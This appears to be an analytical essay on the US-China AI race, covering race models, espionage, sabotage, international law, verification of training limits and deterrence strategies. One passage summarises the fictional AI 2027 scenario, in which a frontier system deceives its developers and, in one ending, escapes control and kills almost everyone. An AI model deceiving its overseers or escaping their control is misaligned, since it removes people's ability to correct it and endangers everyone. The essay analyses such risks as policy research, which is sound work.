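*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and can improve its chances of winning by taking fewer safety precautions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
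| c | A team's capability, drawn at random from 0 to µ |
| µ | How much skill matters compared with cutting corners |
| s | A team's level of safety, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Each team chooses the level of safety, s, that is best for it, given what the others choose.

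If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε becomes more likely to win by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But each of the n teams would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and lowering safety makes the winner's AI more likely to cause a disaster, so the team's expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. With two bitter enemies (n = 2, e = 1) and µ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

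If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up could overtake it only by reducing its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore choose s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to reduce its safety further.

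This is the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity e | Importance of skill µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row of the table. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether it needs to cut corners, whereas one that knows it is weak or has a close rival can. The risk also falls when teams are less hostile to each other and when skill matters more.

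The model does not include theft, but it suggests what theft would do. When everyone knows everyone's capability and e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If theft cut its lead to 0.1, the risk would be 90 per cent. Theft could also bring new teams into the race. With e = 1 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 67 to 83 per cent.

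### Could spying make the race safer?

A government usually knows more about its own country's AI projects than about a rival's. When both sides spy well, they move roughly from the table's fourth column to its fifth. This raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent if the teams are bitter enemies and skill matters a lot (e = 1, µ = 2), but lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent if they are less hostile and skill matters less (e = 0.5, µ = 1). The model's warning about information therefore doesn't apply to espionage in every case. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more when enmity is low and skill matters little.

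A government also could not choose complete ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know more about their own position, because they can test their models and forecast some of the results of a training run.

The model also leaves out false beliefs. Its teams may not know how capable a rival is, but they never wrongly believe that it is about to win. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a mistaken estimate could matter. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own, so it goes ahead. If spies could show that the true chance of a Chinese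 superintelligence was 5 per cent, the United States would do better to wait.

Reassuring intelligence doesn't always stop a project. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for starting the Manhattan Project, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because that reason was gone, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the project had a large budget, and the war with Japan provided another justification for it.

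### What if nobody can keep a lead?

If rivals can soon copy whatever the leader builds, being first is worth less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance might require a lead of many generations of models. Such a lead is hard to build if rivals can steal the leader's weights, distil its models or sabotage its work.

The paper illustrates this with invented scores. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each government, a race between both is worth 1, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. The paper lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not achieve dominance. A government that is certain its rival will hold back then gains nothing by racing, since either choice is worth 3.

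But on these scores, a government still does better to race if there is any chance that its rival will race. If racing alone were worth 2.5, the government would do better to hold back as long as it thought the chance of its rival racing was less than a third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the ranking of the outcomes matters more than the exact numbers, and here a small change in the value of winning changes the ranking.

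If a government expects theft to cut its lead to a few weeks, it might feel pressure to use that lead at once, for example by launching cyberattacks it would otherwise have put off.

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American superintelligence project would help China keep up if China could steal the results, and would give China more reason to attack the project if it couldn't. This dilemma for the United States is weaker if superintelligence would not bring dominance, because China could then tolerate being behind.

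### The costs of secrecy

Tighter security is the obvious response to espionage, but it has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman warn that cutting computers off from outside networks and closely watching staff could be expensive and drive away talented researchers. Putting all the work in a few secure places would also make it easier for an enemy to destroy in one attack.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that laws, public debate and institutions need time and openness to adapt to AI, and that a race allows neither. Rendall and colleagues add that racing would make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. A government that can't see what its rival is doing may also assume the worst. Armstrong and colleagues, who suggest keeping private knowledge secret when enmity is high, acknowledge that secrecy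 can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

Some of these costs are avoidable. A developer can guard its weights closely and still publish how capable its models are and how they failed its safety tests. Publishing this would give a thief little help and might reassure a rival that was overestimating the project, but alarming results would make the rival more worried.

### How the dangers could feed one another

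*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a fictional scenario about a race between the United States and China. In the story, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's best model in early 2027. The American president responds by ordering cyberattacks on China's main AI developer, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its computing to an isolated, heavily guarded site. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and American officials later make contingency plans to bomb Chinese data centres.

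Researchers then find signs that the newest American system is deceiving them. China is only about two months behind, and the people in charge must decide whether to slow down. The scenario has two endings. In one, they keep racing and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down and regain control, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

Each hostile act in the story makes the next more likely. The theft leads to sabotage and shrinks the American lead, so a safety pause looks too risky just when it is most needed. The Chinese developer's defences leave bombing as one of the few ways to stop it.

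The scenario shows how theft, sabotage and threats of attack could reinforce one another, but it isn't evidence that they will. The whole sequence of events is less likely than any single step in it. The American government might not discover the theft, or it might respond with sanctions. China might also lack the chips to make good use of what it stole. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the scenario predicts a race but does not recommend one.

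### Fear of a rival in the 2026 slowdown debate

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that. A developer would lose little of its lead by letting evaluators in, but more by slowing down alone. Fear of competitors could therefore explain why the companies promised to accept evaluators but left the other two steps to collective action, though no company could carry out an industry-wide or global agreement by itself.

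President Trump rejected the idea that AI needed new restraints. The *New York Times* reported on 14 September that he thought a smart president was enough to rein it in. Rendall and colleagues write that his administration is among the critics of regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. They also quote an August essay in which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

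Rendall and colleagues are suspicious of such arguments when they come from the technology industry. They compare its lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. A company that fears regulation benefits if politicians fear China more. But Chinese developers could overtake American ones even if the companies warning about it have selfish motives.

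If Chinese developers are four to six months behind and do not slow down, a three-month American pause would leave the United States one to three months ahead, and a year-long pause would put it six to eight months behind. A pause might set the United States back less than this, because Chinese developers that learn from American models would have fewer new ones to learn from. It would set the United States back more if they stole an unreleased model that the Americans had paused to check.

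## What law, agreements and defences could hold governments back?

International law clearly forbids a country from bombing another's data centre in peacetime, but has no clear rule against spying on it. Lawyers disagree about much of what lies in between. Enforcement is weak, because the International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear only cases that both states have agreed to submit, and the United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council. The law matters mainly because a government that plainly breaks it will have more trouble finding allies and air bases, and will give its victim a better case for retaliating.

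### Spying, theft and trade controls

No treaty bans peacetime espionage as such. Nearly every state punishes foreign spies at home and employs its own abroad, and some lawyers conclude from this that international law permits spying. Others argue that a state violates another's sovereignty when its agents enter the country secretly or break into a computer there. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, says that spying by computer is not unlawful in itself, but that the method used may be.

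Governments also disagree about how sovereignty applies to cyber operations. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no separate rule of sovereignty for them, while France said in 2019 that intrusions into French systems could violate its sovereignty. If Britain is right, a foreign agency that quietly copies an American model's weights breaks American criminal law but probably not international law.

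In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither the United States nor China would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The pledge did not cover spying for national security.

In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline had begun more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye also credited American indictments and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. The hackers may also have become harder to detect. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied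 the accusation.

Even if both governments kept the pledge, it would do little to protect a frontier AI project. A government could steal weights for its army and truthfully say that it had no commercial purpose. The pledge also doesn't cover an insider who copies files without hacking. American agencies have alleged only that the Chinese government was probably aware of distillation, not that it knowingly supported it.

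Bribing or threatening a researcher is a crime in most countries, but the international rule against intervention is narrower. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ said that a state intervenes unlawfully when it uses coercion over matters another state is entitled to decide for itself. Paying an engineer for files doesn't coerce the engineer's government. The court also found that American economic pressure on Nicaragua, including a trade embargo, did not break this rule, although the embargo did breach a treaty between the two countries. Limits on chip exports are therefore hard to challenge as intervention. China complained about the American limits to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, but the United States relies on an exception for national security, and the organisation's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

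### Sabotage and the ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against other states. The *Tallinn Manual* counts a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as force. The experts behind the first edition agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it broke centrifuges. They disagreed over whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to defend itself by force.

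An attack that disabled a data centre's cooling and burned out thousands of chips would resemble Stuxnet. Corrupting the gradients in a training run might cost the developer as much, but it would leave every machine intact, so many lawyers would hesitate to call it force. It could still be unlawful as a violation of sovereignty, or as intervention if the aim was to force a change of policy. The victim could then take countermeasures, which are peaceful acts that would normally break the law, to make the responsible state stop, but it would first have to identify that state.

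The ban on threats complicates MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage. The ICJ advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A government could probably threaten sanctions over a superintelligence project, but not missile strikes, unless it could show that the strikes would be lawful.

### Why a preventive strike would be hard to justify

Article 51 of the Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent. The traditional test comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Mueller notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a pre-emptive war may be legal, but a preventive one usually is not.

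Training a model is not an armed attack, and no treaty forbids it. Until training is finished, nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do, let alone whether its owner will use it against anyone. A government that attacked the project would also have to explain why sanctions or negotiations would not have been enough. Israel had a stronger case for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, since Iraq was a declared enemy and Israel said the reactor was for making bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, still condemned the raid unanimously.

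An attacker's best argument would be that this was its last chance to defend itself, because self-defence would be impossible once its rival had a superintelligence. In 2012 the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem proposed that a government judging whether a threat is imminent should consider whether it will have another opportunity to act, and Britain later endorsed his approach. But Bethlehem was writing about attacks by armed groups, and his test still requires evidence that someone is planning an attack.

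A government that feared an uncontrolled system might plead necessity instead, arguing that breaking the law was the only way to escape a grave and imminent danger. Under the usual statement of this rule, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, necessity cannot excuse breaches of the most fundamental prohibitions, and most lawyers think these include the ban on aggression. The Security Council could authorise a strike on a small country's project, but the United States or China would veto a strike on its own project.

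### When is a data centre a lawful target in war?

Once a war has begun, a different body of law governs what the two sides may attack. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the advantage the attacker expects. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts a similar definition.

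A data centre is a lawful target if it serves only an army and not if it serves only civilians, but many serve both. RUSI, writing about Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026, explained that an attacker can rarely tell whom a data centre serves, because cloud companies don't publish lists of customers and can move work between buildings with little interruption. An attack can also do civilians great harm without killing anyone, since banks and other essential services may depend on the same machines. RUSI thought the harm to civilians might not have been justified even if the buildings had hosted American or Israeli military work.

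If the army plans to use a frontier model in the current war, the data centre training it may count as a target because of that intended use. But a model that might change the balance of power in five years doesn't obviously offer a definite military advantage today.

### A promise not to attack

A non-attack agreement for AI might closely resemble a treaty between India and Pakistan. In December 1988 the two countries agreed not to damage each other's nuclear facilities or help anyone else do so. Each January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities with their coordinates, even when relations were very bad. The treaty has no inspections, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

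Both governments have continued to exchange the lists, even though each list could help the other side choose targets. They have a strong common interest in doing so because an attack on a reactor could spread radiation across a border, whereas a burning data centre would harm few people outside it. More importantly, the treaty doesn't limit how many nuclear weapons each side can build. A similar promise between the United States and China would suit them if they feared an attack more than they feared each other's AI, but neither would keep it for long if it came to believe that the other was about to gain lasting dominance.

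### The dialogue that began in 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026 their officials discussed AI during trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later Trump received Xi at the White House, and the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in general.

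The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) gives the same deadline for the next exchange. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said one purpose of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The alert channel was meant for serious incidents.

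Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's account of the meeting also mentioned keeping AI under human control, but the White House had not yet published its own when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) appeared. Trump said safety measures "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive. Asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

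The leaders talked about AI before the deadline, but no public report appears to confirm that officials held a formal session of the dialogue or that the alert channel is working. A working channel could be useful if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry by accident, because Washington could explain quickly. It would help less with deliberate sabotage, since the saboteur could use it to lie. It also depends on the other side answering, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

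### What it would take to verify a limit on training

A treaty could limit the size of a training run, measured in total operations. That total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run. One Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed of about 990 trillion operations a second would take about 29,000 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. A thousand such chips would take about 29 days, and 16 would take about five years.

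*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a limit of 10²⁴ operations for training a new model. Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times as many. Any group of chips more powerful than about 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Smaller groups would be exempt from this rule because they would take years to reach the training limit.

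Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what they are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep records of its training. An inspector could then repeat short stretches of the training and check that they led to the recorded fingerprints. Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of the chips. If someone used 1 per cent of the registered chips for a forbidden run, and each of those chips held evidence of it, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one.

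This would not cover unregistered chips, so the treaty would also need to track new chips from the factory and find smuggled ones. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit on computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a run of the permitted size would achieve what now takes eight times as much computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research, which is much harder to monitor than chips because a few people can do it on paper.

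AI chips might be built to enforce the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building assurances into the hardware so that states could show that their AI development will not upset the balance of power or undermine anyone's nuclear deterrent. A chip could plausibly block its own use in training runs above a certain size. It is much harder to see how it could detect whether a model would threaten nuclear forces. A government with a good laboratory might also find a way to disable the mechanism.

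Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are pessimistic about limiting AI itself. Civilian and military AI are nearly impossible to tell apart, and both are spread throughout the economy, so inspectors would need broad access, which could reveal industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Governments have reason to worry about this, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

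Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would give military AI distinct hardware, watermarks or safety procedures so that others could recognise it. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of markets. The plan could make weapons easier to count, but it would not reassure a government that feared a general model. The model's owner could train it openly as a civilian product and later use it for war.

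MIRI's proposal allows force as a last resort. Countries would begin with measures such as trade restrictions, and could then sabotage or attack the facilities of a state that persisted in building a superintelligence. States that joined could consent to some of these measures in advance. Because a state that never joined would not have consented, the legal objections to a preventive strike on it would still apply unless the Security Council approved the strike. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

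### Defence, threats and reassurance

A government can also lower the risk of attack without an agreement with its rival. Mueller groups the ways to do this into three approaches: protecting the project, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. Each approach changes a different number in the simple condition for a preventive attack described earlier, in which a rival gains by attacking if q × w × d is greater than 1 − p + c. In the starting example, the left side was 1.25 and the right side 0.7, so the rival attacked.

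| Approach | What it changes | Starting value | Attack stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | q, the chance that an attack halts the project | 0.5 | Below 0.28 |
| Threaten | c, the attacker's losses | 0.3 | Above 0.85 |
| Reassure | d, the loss of power the rival fears | 0.5 | Below 0.28 |

Small changes to all three can work as well as a large change to one. With q and d at 0.4 and c at 0.45, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.85, so the attack is no longer worthwhile.

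Mueller finds drawbacks in protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance. A government has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can then choose a target it left exposed. Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous. A country's attempts to reassure rivals can be undermined by its reputation, which changes slowly, and by anything it does that looks aggressive. Mueller thinks the ability to trace attacks is worth having under any strategy. He also advises the United States not to exaggerate how much AGI would add to its power, though he admits that companies seeking investors have a strong incentive to do so.

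The "AGI Rideout" strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, relies mostly on protection. The United States would make its AI industry better able to survive an attack and would develop ways to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI. It would not try to win the race or slow it down. A more resilient American industry lowers q for China, while better defences against Chinese weapons lower the d that Americans fear and so give the United States less reason to attack first.

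Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines protection with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would be open about its intentions and avoid using new AI abilities to bully others. It would also spy carefully on foreign progress, keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind, and make its whole society more resilient, from power grids to disaster relief. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence by relying on readiness to strike first rather than the ability to retaliate.

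His plan relies on AI advancing gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one country control over the other. If he is right, there will never be a good moment to attack, and governments will give up little by promising not to. If AI research speeds up abruptly, the promise will be hardest to believe when it matters most. *Demonstrating Restraint* reaches a similar conclusion about promises not to exploit an AI lead. A rival that was sure it was about to be dominated would be hard to convince, but the promises could help a great deal with one that was only worried.

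Neither Rideout's plan nor Mazarr's would stop anyone from building a dangerous system, but Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would at least discourage fully automated AI research. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would probably escape control may therefore prefer a treaty, or MAIM despite its dangers. Protection and reassurance look better to someone mainly worried about a war between nuclear powers, because neither country would have to use force first.

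### Can a project be too secure?

Mazarr wants the United States to be open with China, but also to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure. Mueller acknowledges that a government cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. How serious this trade-off is depends on which kind of security a developer chooses.

| Measure | Hinders theft | Hinders sabotage | Hides progress |
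|---|---|---|---|
| Slow outgoing connections for computers that hold weights | Yes | Hardly | Hardly |
| Backups that nobody can alter | No | Yes | No |
| Spare chips and cooling units | No | Yes | No |
| Two people must approve changes to the weights | Somewhat | Yes | No |
| Isolated networks and tightly controlled staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unmarked or underground sites | Hardly | Yes, against missiles | Yes |
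| No published test results | No | No | Yes |

The first four measures leave a rival almost as well informed as before. A developer could adopt all of them and still talk openly about what its models can do. The last three could alarm a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that a rival may fire missiles at the wrong data centre if a government hides its leading project.

Even security that hides nothing can alarm a rival, because it makes the project harder to stop. In the example above, suppose that new defences cut q to 0.2. The rival would then gain from attacking only if it feared a loss of power of more than 0.7, compared with 0.5 at the start. So once the defences are finished, they probably make an attack less likely, unless they come with so much secrecy that the rival imagines something much worse.

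The period before the defences are finished is more dangerous. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the project will lower its probability of winning a future war by 0.5, and a 40 per cent chance that the project is harmless. The expected loss is 0.3, so attacking now brings a net gain of 0.5 × 5 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.05, measured against today's stake. If the rival could wait to find out whether the project was dangerous and attack only if it was, its expected gain would be 0.6 × (1.25 − 0.7) = 0.33, so it would wait. But if the defences will be ready before it finds out, attacking even a dangerous project will no longer be worthwhile by then. The rival would gain nothing by waiting, so it does better to attack now, despite the 40 per cent chance that the project is harmless.

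Israel faced a choice like this when Iran was moving enrichment into a mountain at Fordow. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", after which an Israeli attack could no longer stop its nuclear programme. This was a main argument of those who wanted a strike, but Israel did not attack Iran's enrichment plants until 2025, so a government may hold back even when it expects to lose the chance to act.

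In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences to a few sites each, so that both would remain vulnerable to retaliation. An equivalent for AI would be harder to negotiate, because the defences that keep out a foreign state also keep out criminals and terrorists, and nobody benefits if those groups get the model weights. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who want projects to remain open to sabotage, want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Mueller adds that the American government would struggle to keep its AI industry deliberately vulnerable, because private companies own most of it and it is spread over many sites.

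A developer could reduce the danger by starting with the first four measures in the table, which are quicker than digging a tunnel and which a rival is less likely to misread. Telling the rival about models' abilities would help only if the rival believed it. A government could let foreign experts test a model without giving them its weights, but they would not know whether a better one was running somewhere else. To rule that out, they would need to know where the country's chips were and what those chips were doing. A treaty would require much the same information, which the experts' government could also use to choose targets.
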